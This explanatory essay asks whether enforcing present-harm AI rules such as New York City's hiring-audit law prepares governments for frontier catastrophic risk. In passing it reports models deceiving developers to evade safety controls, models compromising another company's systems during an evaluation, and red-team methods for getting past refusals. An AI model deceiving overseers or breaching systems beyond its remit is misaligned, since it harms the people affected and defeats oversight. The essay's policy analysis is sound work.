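# Whether regulating present AI harms prepares governments for catastrophic AI risk

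## The question and the laws it concerns

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through two kinds of law. The older kind, present-harm rules, deals with damage that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring, privacy breaches, fraud and unsafe products. The newer kind, frontier rules, applies to companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier rules address catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass casualties or of damage on a national or larger scale. Some scholars hold that enforcing present-harm rules gives a government the people, powers and experience it will need to deal with catastrophic risk. Others hold that it locks in a way of regulating that does not suit general-purpose models.

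One example is New York City's Local Law 144, a law on hiring software that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023. According to DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated tool for employment decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Employers and agencies must also publish information about the audit and notify the candidates or employees concerned.

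Suppose a developer in California trains a model that could aid a large cyberattack, which the AI agent incidents of 2026 made more plausible. Does a city office that checks hiring software for bias help a government deal with that model? The office has no mandate over it. But its data scientists, its methods for obtaining documents from companies, and the audit firms that work under its law might all be useful to whoever does. Whether anyone uses them is an empirical question.

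### What a government needs in order to act

Institutional capacity here means legal authority, information, skilled staff, tested procedures, usable precedents and competent outside auditors. DCWP has some of each, and they differ considerably in how far they could be applied to catastrophic AI risk.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has the narrowest authority. It mainly enforces the city's Consumer Protection Law, which forbids deceptive or unconscionable practices in the sale of consumer goods and services. According to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the commissioner can issue subpoenas, and the department can sue for injunctions, restitution and penalties. None of these powers lets the city order a developer to test a model for hacking ability.

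The information an agency needs is also specific to its task. DCWP receives complaints about employers that skipped an audit, and employers must post summaries of audit results. Under a $131.5 million settlement of September 2026, the delivery company DoorDash must set up a system for workers to send trip details directly to the department. An office overseeing frontier models needs different information. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

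Staff seem easier to transfer to frontier oversight. DCWP had about 450 employees in 2026, and the mayor planned to add 71. In September it announced a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. Such people are scarce in government, but finding underpayment in a delivery company's records does not teach them to test whether a model can break into a hospital network. The gain for frontier oversight may therefore be little more than a head start in recruitment.

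Procedures carry over to new areas of regulation more easily than knowledge of a particular technology does. DCWP often opens a case with a request for information, then negotiates, and sues if the talks fail. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, began similarly. Mondaq reports that it gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. The same article advises companies to adapt the procedures they developed for data protection inspections. This may make inspections go more smoothly, but it does not add to a government's capacity.

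A precedent can be a court ruling, a rule or a remedy that officials can invoke again. In October 2026 DCWP proposed a rule that would prevent a company from escaping liability by blaming the technology it relied on. This principle would matter a great deal if an AI agent caused harm without being instructed to. The rule is still a proposal under a city consumer law, and a regulator of frontier AI elsewhere could use its reasoning but could not rely on it as law.

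The last part is outside auditors. Local Law 144 created demand for bias audits, and DCWP held a roundtable with the audit industry before enforcement began. Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028. However, capacity that exists on paper may not be used. The New York State Comptroller found significant gaps in the enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

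### Regulating the use, the model or the company

AI laws also differ in what triggers a duty. Use-based regulation imposes duties according to what a system is used for. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect and required employers to tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. According to the National Law Review, draft state rules would cover software that screens résumés but generally not AI that produces marketing content. If a company used one language model for both tasks, only the résumé screening would require notice.

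The EU AI Act began from the same idea. It sorts applications into four levels of risk, from prohibited practices down to uses with no specific obligations, and places most of its demands on the "high-risk" level. A general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products, is hard to place on this scale. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that such a model has no single purpose that could tie it to a risk category. The final Act therefore has a separate chapter for these models, with further duties for those that carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

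Model-based regulation sets rules according to features of the model itself. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The definition applies whether customers use the model to write poems or to search for flaws in software. Computing power is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can count operations before anybody knows what the finished model can do.

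Entity-based regulation assigns duties according to characteristics of the company. SB 53 is partly entity-based, because it defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. If two companies each train a model above the computing threshold, and one has revenue of $200 million and the other $2 billion, both must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only the company with $2 billion must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. A purely entity-based law would drop the computing threshold and base every duty on a characteristic of the company, such as its research spending.

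Consumer protection law fits none of these designs because it prohibits businesses from deceiving or exploiting their customers, with or without AI. It can therefore apply to a frontier developer that misleads consumers about its product, but it gives regulators no general power to inspect the developer's models.

### The main laws in December 2026

The three American frontier laws share a template of definitions, thresholds and structural requirements, which California adopted first, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists when each of its duties starts,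 and most start in 2028. The table lists these laws alongside the main rules on present harms. In the EU rows, "places on the market" means the first supply of a model in the EU.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | An employer or employment agency uses an automated employment decision tool | DCWP | In force; enforcement since July 2023 | DCWP |
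| EU AI Act, high-risk chapter | A system has a high-risk use, such as hiring | National authorities, for most systems | Adopted; start postponed from August 2026 | Gstrein and colleagues; Mondaq |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | A provider places a general-purpose model on the market; more duties for systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Gstrein and colleagues; Mondaq |
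| Consumer protection law (New York City's version) | A business deceives consumers or treats them unconscionably | DCWP; elsewhere, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | In force; bill to widen the city's powers pending | WilmerHale |
| SB 53, California | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 | National Law Review |
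| RAISE Act, New York | Same thresholds as SB 53 | An office in the Department of Financial Services implements it; the Attorney General enforces it | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration portal open | National Law Review |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Attorney General; incident reports also go to the state emergency agency | Takes effect January 1, 2027; most duties start January 1, 2028 | National Law Review |

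Some of the frontier statutes define catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds. In Illinois, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* adds that the harm must come about in one of a few listed ways, and that California and New York limit the term in the same manner. The list includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That wording covers a model that conducts the attack by itself but may not cover one that coaches a human hacker. The hypothetical Californian model could therefore fall outside the core definition in laws written for models like it.

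The American rows could change soon. No federal statute overrode state AI laws as of November 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), but the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado has replaced that Act, once the leading American example of broad use-based regulation, with a lighter version built on notices. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve state rules for those who deploy and use AI. This division is similar to the one between the two families. Under the bill, a state could keep building its capacity to address present harms but would have little room to use that capacity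 to regulate frontier developers, unless Congress lets stronger state laws stand, as one of the bill's two sponsors now proposes.

### Transfer, lock-in and independence

There are three competing hypotheses about how work on present harms affects frontier oversight. The first, transfer, is that governments oversee frontier AI using capacity they first built to address present harms. If this is true, a new frontier office should show traces of the older work, such as investigators from consumer protection or a legal argument already tested in court.

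Lock-in occurs when a regulatory design persists because it has become hard to change, even where another design would work better. Agencies organize themselves around uses of AI, companies build compliance departments to match, and both then have reasons to resist a different approach. If lock-in affects AI regulation, legislators will probably either be slow to regulate models themselves or force them into categories made for hiring tools and credit scores.

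Both of these hypotheses predict reuse, so distinguishing them requires checking whether a borrowed procedure works for its new purpose. For example, an office that regulates frontier AI might adopt the annual audit from hiring law. If the auditors find a real weakness in how a developer protects its model weights, the transfer is useful. If annual audits replace testing before release, and a developer releases a dangerous model between audits, the borrowed procedure has done harm.

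The third hypothesis, independence, is that the two kinds of oversight grow separately and hardly affect each other. It predicts new statutes, newly recruited staff, and designs copied from other frontier laws. The three states' shared template is some evidence for it, since Illinois took its thresholds from laws on frontier models rather than from its own rules on AI in employment. New York's frontier office also started small. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026.

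There is also evidence that the two kinds of law interact. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state of Illinois and overrides local rules, so Chicago would probably have trouble passing its own version of Local Law 144. In this case a frontier statute limits present-harm rules, whereas most of the debate concerns how present-harm rules affect frontier regulation.

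The independence hypothesis also differs from the view that the two tasks *ought* to be separate. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia came close to that view at a panel in December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. If Congress took his advice, the hypothesis would be more likely to hold, because the experienced enforcers and the frontier regulators would work at different levels of government.

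Each hypothesis could be true of some parts of regulation and not others. For example, staff might move easily from one kind of oversight to the other while legal authority stays limited to particular uses of AI.

### What would count as evidence of transfer

A claim of transfer requires a specific power, person, procedure or precedent that officials reused for frontier oversight, and reason to think it would not have been available without the earlier work on present harms. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a government alarmed by a dangerous model might well have hired the same experts or created the same powers anyway.

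DCWP's commissioner, Sam Levine, illustrates the first condition. He ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission before joining the city, and his proposed rule on hidden fees follows one that the commission proposed while he was there. Because both agencies were dealing with present harms, the example shows that capacity can move between agencies but leaves open whether it can move into frontier oversight.

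Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes a closer candidate, a unit that Attorney General Letitia James announced on November 17, 2026. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and also work on data privacy, scams and online safety. It sits in the division that handles economic justice and will work closely with an existing bureau for internet and technology. If lawyers from that bureau bring their methods to RAISE Act cases, the first condition is met. The second is less certain, since James may have created the unit because the RAISE Act was about to take effect. In that case, frontier rules would have led to expertise that also serves consumers. The two workloads could also compete for the same few specialists, which would be evidence against independence but not for transfer.

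Other reuse falls outside the definition. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already have. The idea may be sensible, but the platform did not come from rules on AI harms. If states adopted the proposal, that would show the value of competent regulators of any kind.

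Resemblance between two laws is even weaker evidence that one prepared the way for the other. New York City's Local Law 144 and Illinois's SB 315 both require independent audits, but to show that the first contributed to the second, one would need to find that firms examining frontier developers include bias auditors, or that the Illinois drafters worked from the city's rules. Comparing places can help test the second condition. If a state with no law on hiring software builds an equally able office for overseeing frontier AI, such a law probably didn't make the difference elsewhere.

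The test is strict and will miss some real transfer, because officials learn things from ordinary cases that don't appear in statutes or staff lists, such as how to tell when a company is stalling.

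## The argument that present-harm rules build capacity

The transfer hypothesis rests on an argument that several authors have made in pieces since 2019. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Governments need institutional capacity to deal with catastrophic AI risk.
2. Capacity takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof of the danger will start too late.
3. Present harms give governments the political support to begin now, and regular cases to practice on.
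4. Officials can reuse much of what they build for present harms when they turn to catastrophic risk.

The conclusion is that governments that enforce present-harm rules now will be better prepared for catastrophic risk later. Hardly anyone disputes that governments need capacity, but the claims about timing and politics are more disputed. The conclusion depends most on the claim that capacity built for present harms can be reused for catastrophic risk.

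### Why governments would have to start early

*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest case on timing. It advises governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build the ability to regulate well in case they later have to. It assumes a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. It also assumes that nobody can confidently predict what such systems will do, that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it will take years to build.

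Governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and write legal powers that are flexible and lawful. Winter and Bullock note that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude and that American federal hiring procedures are outdated. They want governments to employ more experts than current rules require, as a reserve for an emergency.

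None of this favors starting with present harms. Winter and Bullock propose building capacity directly, through reports from frontier developers, government tests of their models and protection for whistleblowers. They cite a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The reports would have given officials practice in handling sensitive information about models. If a government can build capacity this way, it does not need a hiring law to prepare for a dangerous model.

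Present-harm rules give regulators more practice. A department that enforces rules on hiring or consumer fraud deals with complaints all year, and most of its mistakes do little damage. An office that receives five emails a quarter gets little practice in demanding documents from a company that refuses to hand them over, or in defending a decision in court. But the practice helps only if the experienced people, or at least their written procedures, are available when a frontier AI case arrives. Location is a problem in the United States because much of the work on present harms takes place in states and cities, and Winter and Bullock think that state governments generally lack the capacity to process detailed safety reports securely.

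### Whether present harms bring political support

According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. That suggests a lot of political interest in AI, but the count includes bills on rogue AI systems as well as deepfakes and biased decisions, so it does not show how much of that interest came from present harms.

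Support also depends on which groups work together. Researchers have long been divided between those who study problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias and those who worry about AI with broad superhuman abilities. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called this divide a mistake. They argued that people worried about the long term should care about near-term work because the policies and collaborations that form around today's issues could significantly affect long-term outcomes. This claim is modest, and either good or bad effects would support it. A hiring law, for example, might train useful inspectors or leave behind a poor way of regulating.

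Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, proposed that the two communities cooperate through incompletely theorized agreements. In these agreements, an idea borrowed from constitutional law, people settle on a decision without settling the reasons for it. Two judges might both vote to protect a pamphleteer, one because democracy needs criticism of the government and the other because she believes that people have a right to speak their minds. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements where the deeper dispute looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. In AI policy, for example, two people may both want researchers to be careful about publishing work that others could misuse, one because she fears harm to vulnerable groups and the other because he fears the open development of much more advanced systems.

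Stix and Maas contrast a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003, which they think lost the field a chance to shape policy, with the scientists who kept to common goals on missile defense and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. This historical evidence suggests that experts have more influence when they present a united front, but it doesn't show whether an agency built for one purpose can serve another. Stix and Maas are cautious on that question, saying that existing rules will not always suit future problems but often provide the second-best tools when a government has to act quickly. They also warn that an agreement may settle on a principle as vague as "responsible AI development," which an agency cannot train anybody to enforce.

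Arnold and Toner (2024) wrote in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that feuding between "doomers" and "ethicists," their names for the two camps, was weakening opposition to technology lobbyists.

In May 2026 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observed in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that people with opposing views of AI agree on transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety research, but that concrete federal action had yet to follow. California, New York and Illinois did pass laws, and these deal with frontier developers, so catastrophic risk can evidently attract political support of its own. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, even expected fear of catastrophe to bring attention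 and money to rules on discrimination and privacy. Present harms may help to build a coalition, but governments do not seem to need them to start regulating catastrophic risk.

### What officials could reuse

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue that once lawmakers have passed a first set of AI laws, they can meet new threats by amending those laws instead of writing legislation from scratch.

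The laws they have in mind differ greatly from Local Law 144, New York City's rules on hiring software. They want oversight at every major stage, from design and training to the changes developers make after release, and they suggest that rules on present harms might require the government to screen models before deployment. An agency with that power would already be inspecting models, so a test for hacking ability would be a modest addition. For Local Law 144 to serve the same purpose, the city would have to change what the law covers, who enforces it and what the enforcer may demand.

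Amending an existing law may also save less work than expected. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Correcting the threshold would have required a new bill, whereas an agency with the power to redefine which models were covered could have acted much faster. The value of reusing a present-harm law may therefore depend heavily on how much discretion the legislature gave the agency.

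Arnold and Toner looked for policies that people focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophic risk could each support for their own reasons. They want governments to hire and pay AI experts properly, fund the science of measuring AI systems, promote independent audits, track incidents and settle who is liable when AI causes harm. Faster hiring would help with any kind of oversight, because it brings in specialists regardless of what they later inspect. Whether the other policies would help as broadly depends on how they are designed.

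Incident tracking is one example of the capacity that present-harm rules could build. Arnold and Toner want a government-funded public system with investigatory powers, like those in aviation. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, explain why a broad system would matter for catastrophic risk. They report that in June 2026 University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A law that relies on reports about frontier models could miss such an attack. An agency that already takes reports about many kinds of AI products would be more likely to hear about it, provided that its forms and staff could distinguish the attack from an ordinary product fault.

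The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* lists liability first. The center works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it took this proposal from the AI Now Institute's brief on general-purpose AI, which argues that developers should not be able to use a standard disclaimer to escape responsibility. If a court rejected such a disclaimer in a discrimination case, a later court could apply the same reasoning to a developer whose model aided a cyberattack. However, liability works by making companies pay for damage, and some catastrophes would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

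The center also endorses scrutiny of training data and design choices, and human oversight of automated decisions. The call for scrutiny shows that people concerned with present harms have asked governments to regulate models as well as their uses. Human oversight looks harder to apply to catastrophic risks. A recruiter can overrule a program that rejects one candidate, but nobody can approve each action of several hundred AI agents working at machine speed.

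### Red teaming as a test case

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Tokson, Arbel and Lin write that it verifies that a model does not produce toxic output, and that the same procedures also help detect how the model behaves in new situations, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains.

Comparing two tests shows how far this argument holds. In one, testers check whether a chatbot produces abuse, and in the other, whether a model could break into a hospital's network.

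| Step | Test for toxic output | Test for hacking ability | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define failure | Testers describe what counts as abuse | Security experts describe an attack that would do serious damage | Little |
| Get access | The public version is often enough | Testers may need a version that does not refuse | Contracts and confidentiality rules |
| Set up the test | A script sends prompts to the model | The model gets tools and a sealed copy of a network | Little |
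| Attack the model | Testers try rewording, role play and long conversations | Testers use similar tricks to get past refusals, then help the model to do its best | Skill at getting past refusals |
| Record and score | Reviewers or software label each answer | Experts judge how far the attack got and how much help the model needed | Record-keeping and repeated trials |
| Act on the result | The developer adjusts the model and testers try again | The developer may have to restrict or delay the model | The routine of retesting |

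The two tests differ most in what a refusal means. A refusal is the result the developer wants in the test for abuse, but testers learn almost nothing from a refusal in the test for hacking ability, because someone who gets around it or steals the model's weights may still be able to use that ability.

The overlap is therefore greatest when frontier testers want to know whether users can defeat a model's safeguards. A tester who has spent a year getting chatbots to produce slurs could start this work immediately, although she would need a specialist to judge whether the instructions she obtained were dangerous. Measuring the model's underlying ability requires other skills, and the model must be contained during the test. Abusive text produced in a test harms nobody outside the room, but in the summer of 2026, as Matias and Zhang recount, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards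 to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Years of testing for toxic output would not have taught a regulator how to prevent such a breach.

Even the testing methods that carry over have a weakness. Arnold and Toner complained in 2024 that red teamers relied on ad hoc testing and did not produce reproducible metrics, which makes it hard to compare systems. A frontier office that adopted these methods would have the same problem.

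Many agencies that handle present harms would also have more to learn first. Over the past decade, policymakers designed their tools around predictive AI, such as software that scores applicants for jobs or loans. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), which describes this history, predicts that enforcing the law on generative AI, which produces text and images, will require new tools. A bias audit can count how often a program selects men and women, but there is no such count for a chatbot's answers to open-ended questions. An agency would therefore have to learn red teaming before it could pass that skill on.

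### Different audits under one name

Hiring rules and frontier rules may both need audits, but they may need different audits and different auditors. A bias audit under Local Law 144 requires statistics and some knowledge of employment. Winter and Bullock want auditors of frontier developers to verify that a company's policies are adequate to the risks and that the company follows them. Those auditors need to be able to judge computer security and weapons risks, and to notice when an engineer is avoiding a question.

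The institutions around auditors may transfer from present harms to catastrophic risks better than the auditors themselves. Arnold and Toner propose an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Such a board could write one set of rules on conflicts of interest and access to confidential documents for both kinds of audit, and discipline careless firms in both fields. They also suggest that federal agencies require independent certification for at least some of the AI systems they buy, which would give audit firms a steady market. Neither measure guarantees that audits find problems, and only studies of real audits can show whether they do.

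Shared support for a policy also does not guarantee shared institutions. Suppose privacy advocates and people worried about catastrophe together persuade a legislature to require audits. The legislature could create one agency with two mandates, or two agencies that never exchange staff. The coalition would have succeeded either way, but with two separate agencies, the capacity built to regulate present harms would not transfer to catastrophic risk.

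### Resilience as a separate reason

Narayanan and Kapoor support some of the same policies without assuming that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. In such a case, an AI system would cause a disaster by pursuing goals its designers did not intend. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage.

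Narayanan and Kapoor describe many of the measures they favor as "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops. These include more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and mandatory reporting of adverse events, much of which Arnold and Toner also want. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favor openly released models and a variety of regulators, because both prevent the concentration of power, and they concede that such measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Confining powerful models to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would create the concentration of power they fear. They think a compromise between the two positions is unlikely to work. An incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policies for different reasons, could therefore cover expertise and reporting but probably not open models.

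A focus on resilience also changes where capacity is needed. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call for helping schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies find flaws in their own systems, and for better screening of synthetic biology orders. These measures would reduce the damage from an AI-assisted attack, but an agency that regulates AI products would have little role in most of them.

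*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026 after that year's agent incidents, pays more attention to AI companies than earlier statements of the view did. It argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear. It also calls for standards on how AI companies govern themselves. Its position on liability is close to New York City's proposed rule against blaming the technology. Liability is the most promising common ground between resilience and transfer, since consumer agencies already have experience holding companies responsible for their products.

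### Present-harm rules on their own terms

Rules on present harms do not need to be justified by future risk. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of debate. The group concentrates on problems that exist now or will soon, and it holds that today's highly capable models already need urgent governance. A review of *AI as Normal Technology* in the online legal journal Jotwell notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

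On this view, a job applicant rejected by a biased program has been wronged even if the auditor who discovers it never examines a frontier model. Tying the rule to catastrophic risk could even weaken it. If a legislature passed a hiring law mainly to train future inspectors, evidence that their skills don't carry over to frontier AI would become a reason to repeal it. The agency might also neglect routine complaints that have no bearing on frontier AI, even though job applicants need it to handle them.

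The argument that present-harm rules build capacity for managing catastrophic risk is easier to defend if governments have good reason to enforce those rules anyway. Any capacity the rules build then takes little extra effort, so even a small amount of reuse is a gain, unless the rules draw scarce specialists away from frontier work or make frontier models harder to regulate.

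## The argument that use-based rules lock in the wrong framework

Rules on present harms could also slow a government's preparation for catastrophic AI risk. This is the lock-in hypothesis, and it rests on path dependence, the idea from political science that early choices make some later choices harder.

### How institutions get stuck and how they change

The political scientist Paul Pierson set out the theory in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). One of his illustrations is an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red draw and 3/4 after two. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict where, and the first few draws influence the result most.

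Pierson calls this process increasing returns, meaning that each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more attractive. Following the economist W. Brian Arthur, he names four causes, all of which could affect AI regulation. Set-up costs are high, so a company that has paid for a program to comply with hiring rules will not want to pay for a different kind of program. People learn, so inspectors get faster at the kinds of cases they see most. Coordination is valuable because a company with customers in ten states would like all ten to have the same rules. People also act on expectations; for example, audit firms may train staff for the law they think will last.

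The transfer argument also relies on learning. Experience with hiring cases makes an agency better at regulating AI, but it may also lead the agency to treat new problems as if they were hiring cases.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that bad choices persist for long once people know of a better one, because somebody can usually profit from switching. Pierson replied that this correction is weaker in politics. No competitor can put a badly designed agency out of business, and legislators sometimes deliberately write rules that their successors will struggle to repeal.

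The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, warns that early decisions on AI design and governance can create lasting path dependencies, and it uses the early internet as an example. However, it does not conclude that governments should wait. It says that the opportunity to set up effective governance may not last, and companies will form their own habits if no law exists. Path dependence is therefore a reason to choose the first rules carefully.

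Institutions can also change a great deal without a sudden break. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe four ways this happens in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010).

- **Layering:** lawmakers add new rules beside the old ones. Illinois passed SB 315 on frontier developers and kept its rules on AI in employment.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same while their effect changes. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations will miss more and more dangerous models if developers learn to achieve the same capability with less computing power.
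- **Conversion:** officials turn existing rules to a new purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long had the power to act against deceptive business practices. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on deceptive AI systems that would also treat some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal rules.
- **Displacement:** lawmakers remove the old rules and put new ones in their place, as Colorado did with its AI Act in May 2026.

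Mahoney and Thelen expect reformers to add new rules alongside old ones (layering) where opponents are strong enough to prevent repeal and the old text leaves little room for reinterpretation. They expect them to redirect existing rules to new purposes (conversion) where opponents are weaker and officials have more discretion. A government can use either route to regulate models without first repealing a use-based law, so lock-in is a serious problem only if that law obstructs both.

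### Legal categories and technical standards

A use-based law has to state which uses it covers. EU product law relies on a system's "intended purpose," and Colorado's new Automated Decision-Making Technology Act relies on "consequential decisions," such as those about jobs, loans, insurance and health care. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), developers must give their business customers documents on intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of training data. But the Act exempts a developer who has no actual knowledge that its product is part of a system used for consequential decisions.

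A company that sells access to a general-purpose model may not know which of its customers use it to screen résumés. It could then owe those customers nothing under Colorado's ADMT Act, although it knows far more than they do about how the model behaves. Suppose Colorado's legislators later amended the Act to make developers test models for hacking ability. The duty would apply to models that influence decisions about people, but not to an equally dangerous model that nobody uses for such decisions. The legislators would do better to write a separate statute, as California did. An older law's unsuitable categories cause delay mainly when legislators insist on amending that law instead of writing a new one.

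Technical standards, which turn general legal duties into detailed instructions, could be harder to replace. Committees write them by consensus, which can take years. Late standards were one reason EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Once a standard exists, companies pay consultants and certifiers to help them meet it, and will want the next law to accept the same certificate.

Colorado's original AI Act encouraged this kind of investment. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that a company could defend itself against the attorney general if it followed a recognized framework and had found and fixed its own violations. One such framework was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. Many companies planned their compliance budgets around this defense, but the replacement law dropped it. Their investment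 in standards did not prevent the change, although the standards still exist and a future law could adopt them.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would limit state laws on frontier developers, might lock in the wrong framework. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to write safety frameworks that incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry approaches. A standard like ISO/IEC 42001 could help organize that work, but it contains no test of whether a model could attack a power grid. The bill partly addresses this weakness by giving a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which could go beyond existing standards.

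### Interests in the existing rules

Companies that have already spent money on compliance often ask for new rules to resemble the old ones. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked Colorado to make its rules fit existing compliance regimes and to apply them no earlier than twelve months after final publication. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, similarly advises companies to build on their privacy programs. This is reasonable for a law on automated decisions, because those decisions often use personal data that privacy programs already cover. A frontier developer would have a weaker case for reusing its privacy program, because protecting customers' data is a different task from keeping a model under control.

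Legislators protect their positions too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Semafor. Their committees have authority over subjects such as commerce, so it is natural for them to divide AI by use, whereas a panel on AI could consider the models as a whole.

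A more general worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that oversees it. *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments have incentives to protect small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense and little incentive to deal with AI systems that act against human interests. In the comments on the post at LessWrong, one reader summed up the case for regulation by saying that it often misfires but that a world without it would be in even more trouble. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had not thought much about how capture might make the danger worse.

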